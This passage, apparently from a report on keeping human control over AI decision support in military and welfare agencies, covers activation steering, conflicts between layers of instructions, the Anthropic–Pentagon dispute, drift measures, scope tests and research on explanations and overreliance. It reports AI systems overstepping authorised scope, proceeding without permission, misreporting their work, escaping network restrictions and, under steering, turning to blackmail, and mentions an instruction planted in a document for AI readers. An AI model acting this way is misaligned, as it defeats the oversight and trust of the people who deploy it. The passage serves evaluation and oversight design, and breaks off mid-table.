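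Managers set priorities too, and these can steer operators as well as the software. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that some military interfaces, which she doesn't name, set high quotas for hits and award points that bring a battalion more weapons and resources. Such a scheme would give operators a reason to accept a doubtful nomination.

The operator can ask for a shorter summary, exclude a source, or tell a language model that it has confused two streets. These corrections take seconds and, unlike an override, can improve later answers, but they often last only until the operator closes the session.

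### Adjusting a model's activations

Engineers with access to a model's weights can also intervene while it runs. In activation steering, they run the model on texts that show some trait, such as caution, and on texts that lack it. They subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other, which gives a direction *v* that roughly corresponds to the trait. Then they add a multiple of it to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

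h′ = h + α · v

Increasing α strengthens the effect, but the text eventually starts to become incoherent. The method needs no retraining and could, in principle, give a manager a control for how cautious the model is.

Steering a model through its activations isn't dependable yet. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) note that earlier evaluations, including well-known ones of activation steering, score a single quantity, such as the probability of the desired behaviour. Such a score can't reveal side effects. They also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which, according to its subtitle, simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that an engineer can turn up or down.

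In Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens, swapping the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" worked as intended, but suppressing the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" sometimes led the model to blackmail. An engineer who suppresses one pattern in a deployed system may not know what else depends on it. An agency would do better to try a written instruction first and use activation steering only in the laboratory.

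### When the layers conflict

Restrictions from training can override any settings people apply later. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had a legitimate use for the answers but needed Anthropic's help to get them. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to arrange suitable access.

When an agency's instructions conflict with an operator's request, the outcome is harder to predict. Developers train language models to put standing instructions ahead of a user's request, but this learned tendency can fail. Suppose the agency has told the model to label single-source claims "unconfirmed", and an analyst asks for a plain yes or no. The model might keep the label, drop it, or write "yes" and put the caveat three paragraphs down. Even if the model follows the agency's rule, the analyst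 may believe she got the plain answer she asked for. The agency should decide in advance which instruction prevails, and the display should show when the system has not followed a request.

A conflict can arise even when nobody disagrees. For example, a commander sets the threshold at 0.90, then the developer supplies a new model whose confidence figures run higher, and the system produces twice as many nominations at the same threshold. Or a captured document contains an instruction for AI systems to ignore a certain address. Its author has no authority over the system, but the model receives the instruction as text, just as it receives the analyst's request.

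### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An agency can settle most of these conflicts by changing its own settings, but not when the developer and the customer disagree about who may set the limits, as Anthropic and the Pentagon have since late 2025.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

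Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exception. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because, he said, current models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He defined such weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely, so the restriction would not rule out software that recommends targets to a person. He accepted that the military makes military decisions. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described the two exceptions as limits on high-level areas of use that gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions.

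The Department of War had said in January that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception.

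The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the prohibited uses. DW quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about whether a supplier may add its own limits to those in the law than about the two uses.

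The litigation depended partly on how much control Anthropic has over Claude. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the government's measures unlawful. It found that the usage policy is purely contractual and that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. The military version of Claude includes a monitor that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

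On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a designation under a different statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design the model to refuse work the contract allowed. In its view, the law didn't require a bad motive because it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has since asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

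The technical findings are easier to reconcile than the verdicts because they concern different layers. Anthropic can't access a deployed model, but it chose in training what the model tends to refuse, and it will choose again for the next version. The Pentagon can check for refusals by running its own lawful tasks before it approves a model. Hidden flaws are harder to rule out, as the experiments with planted behaviours showed, but that is true of every supplier. An "any lawful use" clause solves neither problem, because it removes the usage policy without changing what the model learned in training.

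The White House told agencies in June to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That gives the government control over changes after delivery. The developer still decides how the system is trained before delivery, unless the government trains its own models or negotiates a say in training.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

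Whoever holds a control needs to know whether it works. A tester can find out by comparing how the system behaved at the start, how someone asked it to behave, and how it behaved afterwards. If the tester describes each of these with a set of scores between 0 and 1, each is a point in space, and the error is the distance between the requested point and the achieved one.

Suppose an agency wants its intelligence summaries to express more doubt about weak sources without becoming more alarming. It rewrites the standing instructions and scores the summaries again.

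| | Expressed doubt | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Goal | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Result | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The summaries fall 0.1 short of the requested doubt. They also drift by 0.2 towards alarm, which nobody requested. The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the total:

total error = √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22

When a request changes several scores at once, the same split needs a little vector arithmetic. With *s* for the start, *g* for the goal and *r* for the result:

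u = (g − s) / |g − s|

shortfall = (g − r) · u

drift = |(g − r) − shortfall · u|

Here *u* is the requested direction, and a negative shortfall means that the system overshot.

Very different failures can produce the same total error. Summaries that scored 0.38 for doubt and 0.5 for alarm would also have an error of 0.22, but all of it would be shortfall, and the agency could ask again more firmly. Summaries that scored 0.6 for doubt and 0.72 for alarm would have the same error, but they would express exactly the right amount of doubt in much more frightening language, and an agency that measured only doubt would record a complete success.

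Testers can detect drift only on the scales they include. A welfare office that corrects the effect of a postcode should run the same past claims through the system before and after the correction, and also compare the scores for second jobs, late payrolls and other neighbourhoods. The measured drift also depends on how each scale is set, so doubling the length of the alarm scale would double the drift without changing the summaries.

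### What happened when researchers measured it

Chang and colleagues, who developed this measure, also express each part as a proportion. They divide the shortfall or overshoot by the distance requested, and the drift by the distance the system moved. In the example, the proportions are 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and 0.2/0.36 = 0.55.

They applied the measure to rewriting, using fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses and gave each one 32 goals, which made 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four features, with instructions such as "make this slightly more formal and much shorter". The goals covered unusual combinations as well as common ones, because a test built from ordinary chat logs would include few requests for text that is both more formal and shorter.

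Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median total error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the levels at random. Larger models were better at changing a text by the requested amount. The proportional miss in the requested direction fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Drift barely improved with size. The best model's median drift was 0.718, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

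Some of this drift came from features that usually go together. Difficult prose tends to be formal, and when asked for more difficult text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 generally made the text more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. Expressed doubt and alarm could be linked in the same way in an intelligence summary.

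Adding an instruction to change nothing else left most of the drift in place. Generating many versions and keeping the best worked better, but each doubling of the number of versions cut the median error by at most 0.031. The researchers then trained the small Llama model further on requests to change either difficulty or formality, with no other attributes to control. The table gives the average results.

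| | Total error | Proportional miss in the requested direction | Proportional drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 versions, no further training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce drift only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training the model to reduce total error cut that error by more than half but did not reduce drift. Drift had been low before training partly because the model returned the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which causes no side effects but also makes no progress. Training only to reduce drift nearly eliminated it but made the model miss its target by more than the distance requested. An agency that judges a supplier only on the absence of side effects might therefore get a system that hardly responds to its requests.

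These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers do not describe the best systems of late 2026. Rewriting a Reddit post is also very different from ranking targets. The method transfers better than the numbers, and the results are a good reason to measure drift separately.

### Long tasks and conflicting instructions

Chang and colleagues scored one reply to one request. A system that works through hundreds of documents may follow an instruction at the beginning and stop following it later. To test this, an agency could tell the system to treat any report over a year old as unconfirmed, and place old reports at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th positions in the pile. If the system handles fewer of the late ones correctly, it is following the instruction less reliably as it works through the pile.

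A system can fail to follow an instruction during a long task even if it doesn't become less likely to follow it as the task goes on. If a system follows the instruction 99% of the time and each step is independent, its chance of following it for 100 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. A demonstration with five documents would hardly distinguish the two systems.

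To test how a system handles conflicting instructions, testers can set each layer of instructions against the others: the agency's rule against an analyst's request, a commander's new priority against an old standing instruction, and a sentence planted in a document against all of them. They should record beforehand which instruction ought to prevail, then count how often it does and how often the system tells the operator that it set her request aside.

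### Staying within authorised scope

Software that only ranks a list has little opportunity to exceed its authority, but software that gathers its own evidence might open a database it isn't permitted to search or request a drone flight without being instructed to. An analyst could then receive a plausible nomination without knowing how the system obtained the evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this kind of failure in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it depends on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 had fewer tests. In some runs, Astra continued even after explicit instructions that anything not listed was out of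 scope. Its reasoning sometimes described an action as out of scope, but it went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation, so the percentages don't predict how often a deployed system would do this. But the tests show that a newer, more capable model can be worse at staying within its limits. An agency therefore can't assume that an upgrade is safe because the previous model passed.

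OpenAI then found a similar problem in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation or for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in OpenAI's tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

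The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it remains hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A test that counted only completed tasks might have rated GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement. The press reports describe the kinds of failure but not how often they occurred, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Still, OpenAI held back a finished product because of scope tests, which suggests such tests can be specific enough to act on.

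A system's inaccurate reports about its own work would be a serious fault in decision support. If the system falsely reports that it searched only permitted databases, the analyst has no reason to correct it. Testers need to compare the system's reports with logs that it can't edit.

### Stopping the system

An off switch that works in a demonstration may still work too late in real use. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The tolerable delay depends on what the system controls. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize.

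Switching off a decision support system does not recall the advice it has already given. In a realistic test, evaluators would plant a fault, wait for the staff on duty to notice it and stop the system, and count the bad nominations that still reach a commander. If the faulty system produced 20 nominations an hour, a delay of two and a half hours would let through about 50. The test should involve whoever would have the authority to stop the system overnight. For Claude on the Pentagon's networks, the government would have to provide that person, because Anthropic cannot shut it down.

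## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

A caseworker who can't adjust the system has to catch its mistakes one claim at a time. An explanation helps her if it makes a mistake easier to find than if she worked through the claim from scratch. For example, she can check "Two months' pay arrived in April" against the payslips. A paragraph about the claimant's "irregular income profile" gives her nothing to look up, and if it is well written, it may only make her more willing to suspend the payment.

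### When a check is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is usually a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can solve the task alone, check the advice, or accept it, and accepting it takes the least effort. Many experiments used explanations that took as much work to check as the task itself. In one, people could guess the calories in a photograph of a meal, or check the AI's guess by adding up the calories of each ingredient. Unsurprisingly, many did neither and accepted the AI's guess.

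In simplified form, a check is worth making if

d · p · L > c

Here *p* is the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would expose wrong advice, *L* is the loss she would avoid, measured by the time she would give up to avoid it, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose the caseworker would give up 60 minutes to avoid suspending an honest claimant's payment. If she thinks 10% of the flags are wrong and a check would expose 90% of those, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 = 5.4 minutes to her. She will spend one minute on the payslips if the explanation points to them, but she won't spend 15 minutes searching the whole file.

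If a fluent explanation convinces her that only 1% of the flags are wrong, the same check is worth about half a minute, so she skips even the payslips. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance by making checks quicker or more likely to catch errors, and increase it by making the advice seem safer than it is. The inequality leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads her to reject advice that was right.

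Three predictions follow. Explanations should reduce overreliance most when the task is hard to do without help. They should work better when they are easier to check, even if their content stays the same. And people should check more when a correct answer is worth more to them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the named exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

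In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve alone. In mazes of 25 by 25, the estimate showed less overreliance but was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In mazes of 50 by 50, the path clearly reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that overall accuracy rose too. The accuracy result matters because the main measure covered only wrong advice, and a large rise in rejections of right advice would have cancelled the gain.

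Another 170 people received the path in words, such as "left, up, right". In the medium and hard mazes, they followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and they did no better than people who saw no explanation. The words contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace the path themselves, square by square.

A third version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice. This help is odd because software that can detect the crossed wall could withhold the advice. In a further study with 114 participants, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

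All three predictions held, but the maze was an easy test because every wrong answer left a mark that anyone could recognise. By contrast, a two-year-old report about a weapons store looks much like a current one.

### When nobody can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Complementary performance means that a person with an AI does better than either does alone.

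Good explanations have been compared to the solutions of certain hard problems in computer science, which take a long time to find but little time to check. For example, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm where he was born. But a person can't confirm whether a reviewer liked a film from the phrases an AI highlights in the review, because the AI may have highlighted "the special effects wowed me" and missed the disappointed conclusion.

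Some explanations can also confirm a correct answer without being able to rule out a wrong one, as when a legal path proves that a maze has an exit but an illegal path doesn't prove that it has none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit does little to show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, though they didn't test this. If they are right, when software recommends one course of action to a commander, a detailed justification of that plan may be less useful than a brief, comparable account of the plans the software rejected.

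An explanation of the model's process could still expose a gross mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, so the person notices nothing amiss. It may also be right for a bad reason, and a person who spots the bad reason may reject a correct answer. In the error formula, this second case raises *u*, the rate of rejecting right advice, without lowering *f*, the rate of following wrong advice.

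Sometimes no one can verify an answer at the time of the decision. For example, when a court asks whether a defendant will reoffend, no list of factors can show what he will do next year. The difference between the two accounts matters in practice because more time or a larger reward should help when people fail to check because it takes too much effort, as it did in the mazes, but neither will make much difference when there is nothing to check.

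To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, which covered trivia, other question answering and mazes. All five showed complementary performance, meaning that people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not show it, including one on the treatment of sepsis. The remaining three did, but people working with the AI performed just as well without the explanations.

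This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld drew it from published results, and someone else might have classified the explanations differently. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could prevent many mistakes and still leave the operator less accurate than the AI alone.

Even perfect verification doesn't guarantee a good decision. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Thanks to its explanations, both can always tell when it is right, and otherwise they solve the problem themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone, and Blake 50%. With the AI, their accuracy is

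Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Neither ever follows wrong advice, but Blake is wrong almost half the time. A caseworker who correctly rejects "undeclared income" still has to work out what the claimant is owed.

### Explanations and sources in language-model answers

Explanations from language models are a harder case than highlighted paths because they are fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

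| What accompanied the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more confident and more likely to follow Theta's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to follow Theta's advice when it was right and less likely when it was wrong.

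The best choice still depends on how often the system is right. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers would lead to about 279 errors with explanations and 308 with sources, because most of the advice would be worth following. If following wrong advice did ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, sources would lead to less harm than explanations, at 921 units against 1,024, where one unit is the harm from rejecting one piece of right advice. A ministry could reasonably make different choices for target nominations and routine paperwork.

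Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, so these rates don't show how often people would follow wrong answers in a real office. People's intuitions on these questions tended to be wrong, which is why they followed wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw only the answer. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

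Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the clicks may not have caused all of this difference. Those who clicked also took about twice as long over the question, and they still got most of these questions wrong even though the sources were accurate.

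People also rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still followed them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. For example, Theta's explanation of its wrong answer about Brazil gave the country 213 million people and the continent 430 million, or about half, which contradicted the answer. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

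In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT itself in June 2024. The participants accepted nine of its 13 wrong first answers. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong, but only three of 47 final answers changed. Checking sources was more useful, accounting for seven of the 11 times a participant got the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one.

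### Putting the evidence on the same screen

Designers can put the evidence beside the advice if people don't click on links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as its construction used. Everyone could open two evidence documents without leaving the page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and a certainty figure.

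| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. About two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The control group opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Explanations thus replaced some of the reading without a clear rise in mistakes, although they might replace more of it in a busy office.

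Warren and colleagues gave evidence to everyone, so their experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed to the gap between the 35.5% here and the much higher rates in the Theta experiment. Participants could also do more research instead of using the verdict, which is an easier way to doubt an AI than committing to the opposite answer. An analyst has a similar option if they can ask for another drone pass, but not if they have to decide before a vehicle drives off.

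The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants didn't know where the documents came from. Some tried to guess a document's reliability from its style, and several trusted documents more when they contained statistics. Showing evidence without its source may therefore create a new vulnerability to planted documents, because an enemy can invent statistics.

### The same kind of explanation in different tasks

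*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which the results depended on the task. In the first, 100 people solved visual puzzles by inferring a missing panel. Without help, they were right 24.6% of the time. With an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten, their accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no form of support was reliably better than showing the AI's answer alone.

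People seemed to catch the AI's mistakes least often when they read explanations written by a language model. When the AI was wrong, these people found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities for each option. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences among the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

The second experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time, and each group had 20 people.

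| Support | Followed right answers | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the language model's explanations improved both rates, which the Theta explanations did not. A plausible reason is that readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, whereas a verbal description of a visual pattern still leaves them to work out the pattern themselves. The group also beat the AI's 60%, but because no group worked unaided, it is unclear whether the explanations produced full complementary performance.

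The accuracy advantage is large for such small groups. The evidence on recovery from wrong answers is less reliable, because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. People still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

This result complicates Fok and Weld's classification. They had listed the written explanations from an earlier logical reasoning study as unable to support verification, and the LSAT experiment took its expert explanations from that study. Either ChatGPT-5 wrote explanations that were easier to check, or its mistakes were easier to see once written out. Either way, whether an explanation supports verification depends on its text as well as on the task.

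Loan decisions are closer to the work of a public agency. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people judge eight loan requests with various kinds of explanation. Lists of the features that influenced the AI's prediction did not improve accuracy over the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the AI to give the opposite answer, improved it, although people found them harder to understand.

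The counterfactuals helped when the AI was right, by making people more willing to accept good advice and reducing their mental effort. In an accurate system, this may be a larger benefit than catching more bad advice, but it isn't evidence that counterfactuals would help a loan officer do the latter.

### What the newer experiments changed

Doubts about explanations became prominent around 2021. Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether a text was positive or negative and to answer logic questions. People and the AI were about equally accurate on these tasks. As Fok and Weld describe the results, people who saw the AI's answer and a confidence score did better than people or the AI alone, and adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. When the AI was wrong,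 people did worse than they would have without it.

Pairing people with an equally accurate AI was an important improvement. In many earlier experiments the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it raised their accuracy. An explanation could look helpful just because it made people follow the AI more often. The best policy in those experiments would have been to remove the person.

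The Theta experiment reproduced the main finding with modern language models, but results from the mazes and the LSAT questions changed the interpretation of that finding. It now seems that people engage with an explanation when it lets them check the advice without too much effort, whereas in 2021 it was reasonable to conclude that they don't engage with explanations.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found similarly mixed results. Explanations based on features or similar past examples, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, had no clear effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately. Second opinions and measures that made people think did help. They did not pool the results into an average effect. Experiments with military operators and studies of public officials need separate treatment because both groups have knowledge that the lay participants in most of these studies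 lack.

### Making people think before they see the advice

An interface can make it harder for operators to accept advice without checking it, using measures called cognitive forcing. The software may withhold its advice until the operator records her own answer, or make her wait before she sees the explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures reduced overreliance but also made people less willing to follow correct advice. With a highly accurate system, that can make outcomes worse overall, unless following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice.

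Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Cau and Spano note that people who enjoy effortful thinking generally performed better in Buçinca's experiment, and that people who don't found the task more demanding. An agency that introduced forcing might therefore help caseworkers who enjoy such thinking but tire the others. In their own loan study, however, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between the two groups.

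People who answer a question before seeing the AI's suggestion can still abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then saw it again with some further support. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one in 94 of 203 cases. When the AI was right, people corrected 200 of their 481 initial mistakes.

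Among the further forms of support, showing people the AI's confidence beside their own improved accuracy. Asking people to state their own confidence didn't significantly improve it, and neither did questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect. Each form of support had only 18 participants. The paper's abstract and results also disagree about whether text and visual explanations raised accuracy, so the findings on those explanations are best left aside.

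A first answer also leaves a record. If an analyst writes "bakery" and changes it to "weapons store" after seeing the advice, a reviewer can ask what persuaded her. Without the first entry, the final decision looks like her own judgment. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies asked for an initial answer, largely because the measures of reliance required one. Much of what researchers know about explanations therefore comes from people who had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Operators who see the advice first may rely on it more.

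If an analyst handles 50 nominations a day and spends five minutes judging each one before she sees the software's advice, these first judgments take more than four hours a day. That may defeat the purpose of the software. An agency could require a first judgment only for decisions it can't reverse, such as strikes, and for a random sample of the others to measure how often the advice changes people's minds.

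Fok and Weld mention a gentler design in which the software presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. The operator then has to form her own view, but she loses the benefit of a recommendation from a system that may be more accurate than she is.

### Whether to explain, simplify or just test

The experiments bear on a wider dispute about what to require of AI in high-stakes decisions. Some people want agencies to avoid opaque models and use ones that people can read directly, such as a short list that assigns points to each risk factor. They argue that an explanation added to an opaque model is only an approximation, so the operator has to question both the advice and the explanation, while a readable model needs no separate explanation.

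This is a strong argument that readable models give faithful explanations, but a weaker one that they improve decisions. Fok and Weld cite two studies, one of them by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on apartment prices, in which readable models gave people no significant advantage over explanations of opaque ones. A large model may also be readable in principle but contain too many numbers for anyone to check. Knowing how many points a late payroll adds also doesn't tell a caseworker whether the claimant hid any income.

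The advantage of a readable model is that it is easier to repair. If the model adds three points for a postcode, an auditor can see and remove them.

A second position is that operators should follow a system if trials show it is right more often than they are, even if nobody can say how it works. The visual puzzles give this some support. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and used the person's answer otherwise. People who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers made the calculation afterwards from those people's answers, so the rule still needs a test on new cases.

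Fok and Weld make a related argument that operators shouldn't be judged only by whether the AI's advice turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even in the rare cases when it is wrong. Or suppose two borrowers have identical files and the AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. It seems unfair to call the loan officer's reliance on the AI appropriate for the borrower who repaid and inappropriate for the one who defaulted, since she couldn't have told them apart.

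They therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the operator followed whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. This is a better way to assess the operator's conduct, but an agency still has to count outcomes, because a mistaken strike kills people even if the operator's choice was reasonable.

A model's accuracy in testing is also weak evidence of how it will perform under different conditions, such as in a city that wasn't in its data or against an enemy who has learned to fool it. Someone has to notice that the present case is different, and the date and origin of the evidence can help them do so even when an explanation of the model's calculations can't.

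A third view is that explanations mainly help the people who build and audit systems, and that operators gain little from them. Fok and Weld come close to this view. They accept that explanations may help with debugging, regulatory audits and discovering new knowledge, and they criticize only their use in individual decisions. The results for feature lists fit this view well. Engineers can discover that a model relies on date stamps by examining hundreds of lists, but a single list usually isn't enough for an operator to tell whether the answer is wrong.

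It goes too far as a rule for everything that accompanies a recommendation. The sources in the Theta experiment and the written arguments for the LSAT questions helped people with single decisions without describing how the model worked. An agency could give its engineers the feature lists and show its operators the original documents, with their dates, on the same screen as the advice.

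## Experiments on military tasks

A soldier who directs drones may have half a minute for a decision and several vehicles to watch, while people who solve mazes or LSAT questions in an experiment can usually take their time. Researchers who work with armed forces have therefore run their own experiments, mostly in simulators, on what an operator should see beside a recommendation. They study transparency, which means how much a display shows of the software's plans, reasoning and predictions. Transparency doesn't guarantee interpretability, because an operator can see all of the system's reasoning and still misjudge when it will fail.

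### Three levels of transparency

Much of this work uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapted it from a theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. The model lists what a system should show to support each step. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

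| Level | What the system shows | Target nomination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and proposed action | Strike the building at 22:00 |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | A phone and a truck suggest the wanted man is inside; the street is busy until 21:30 |
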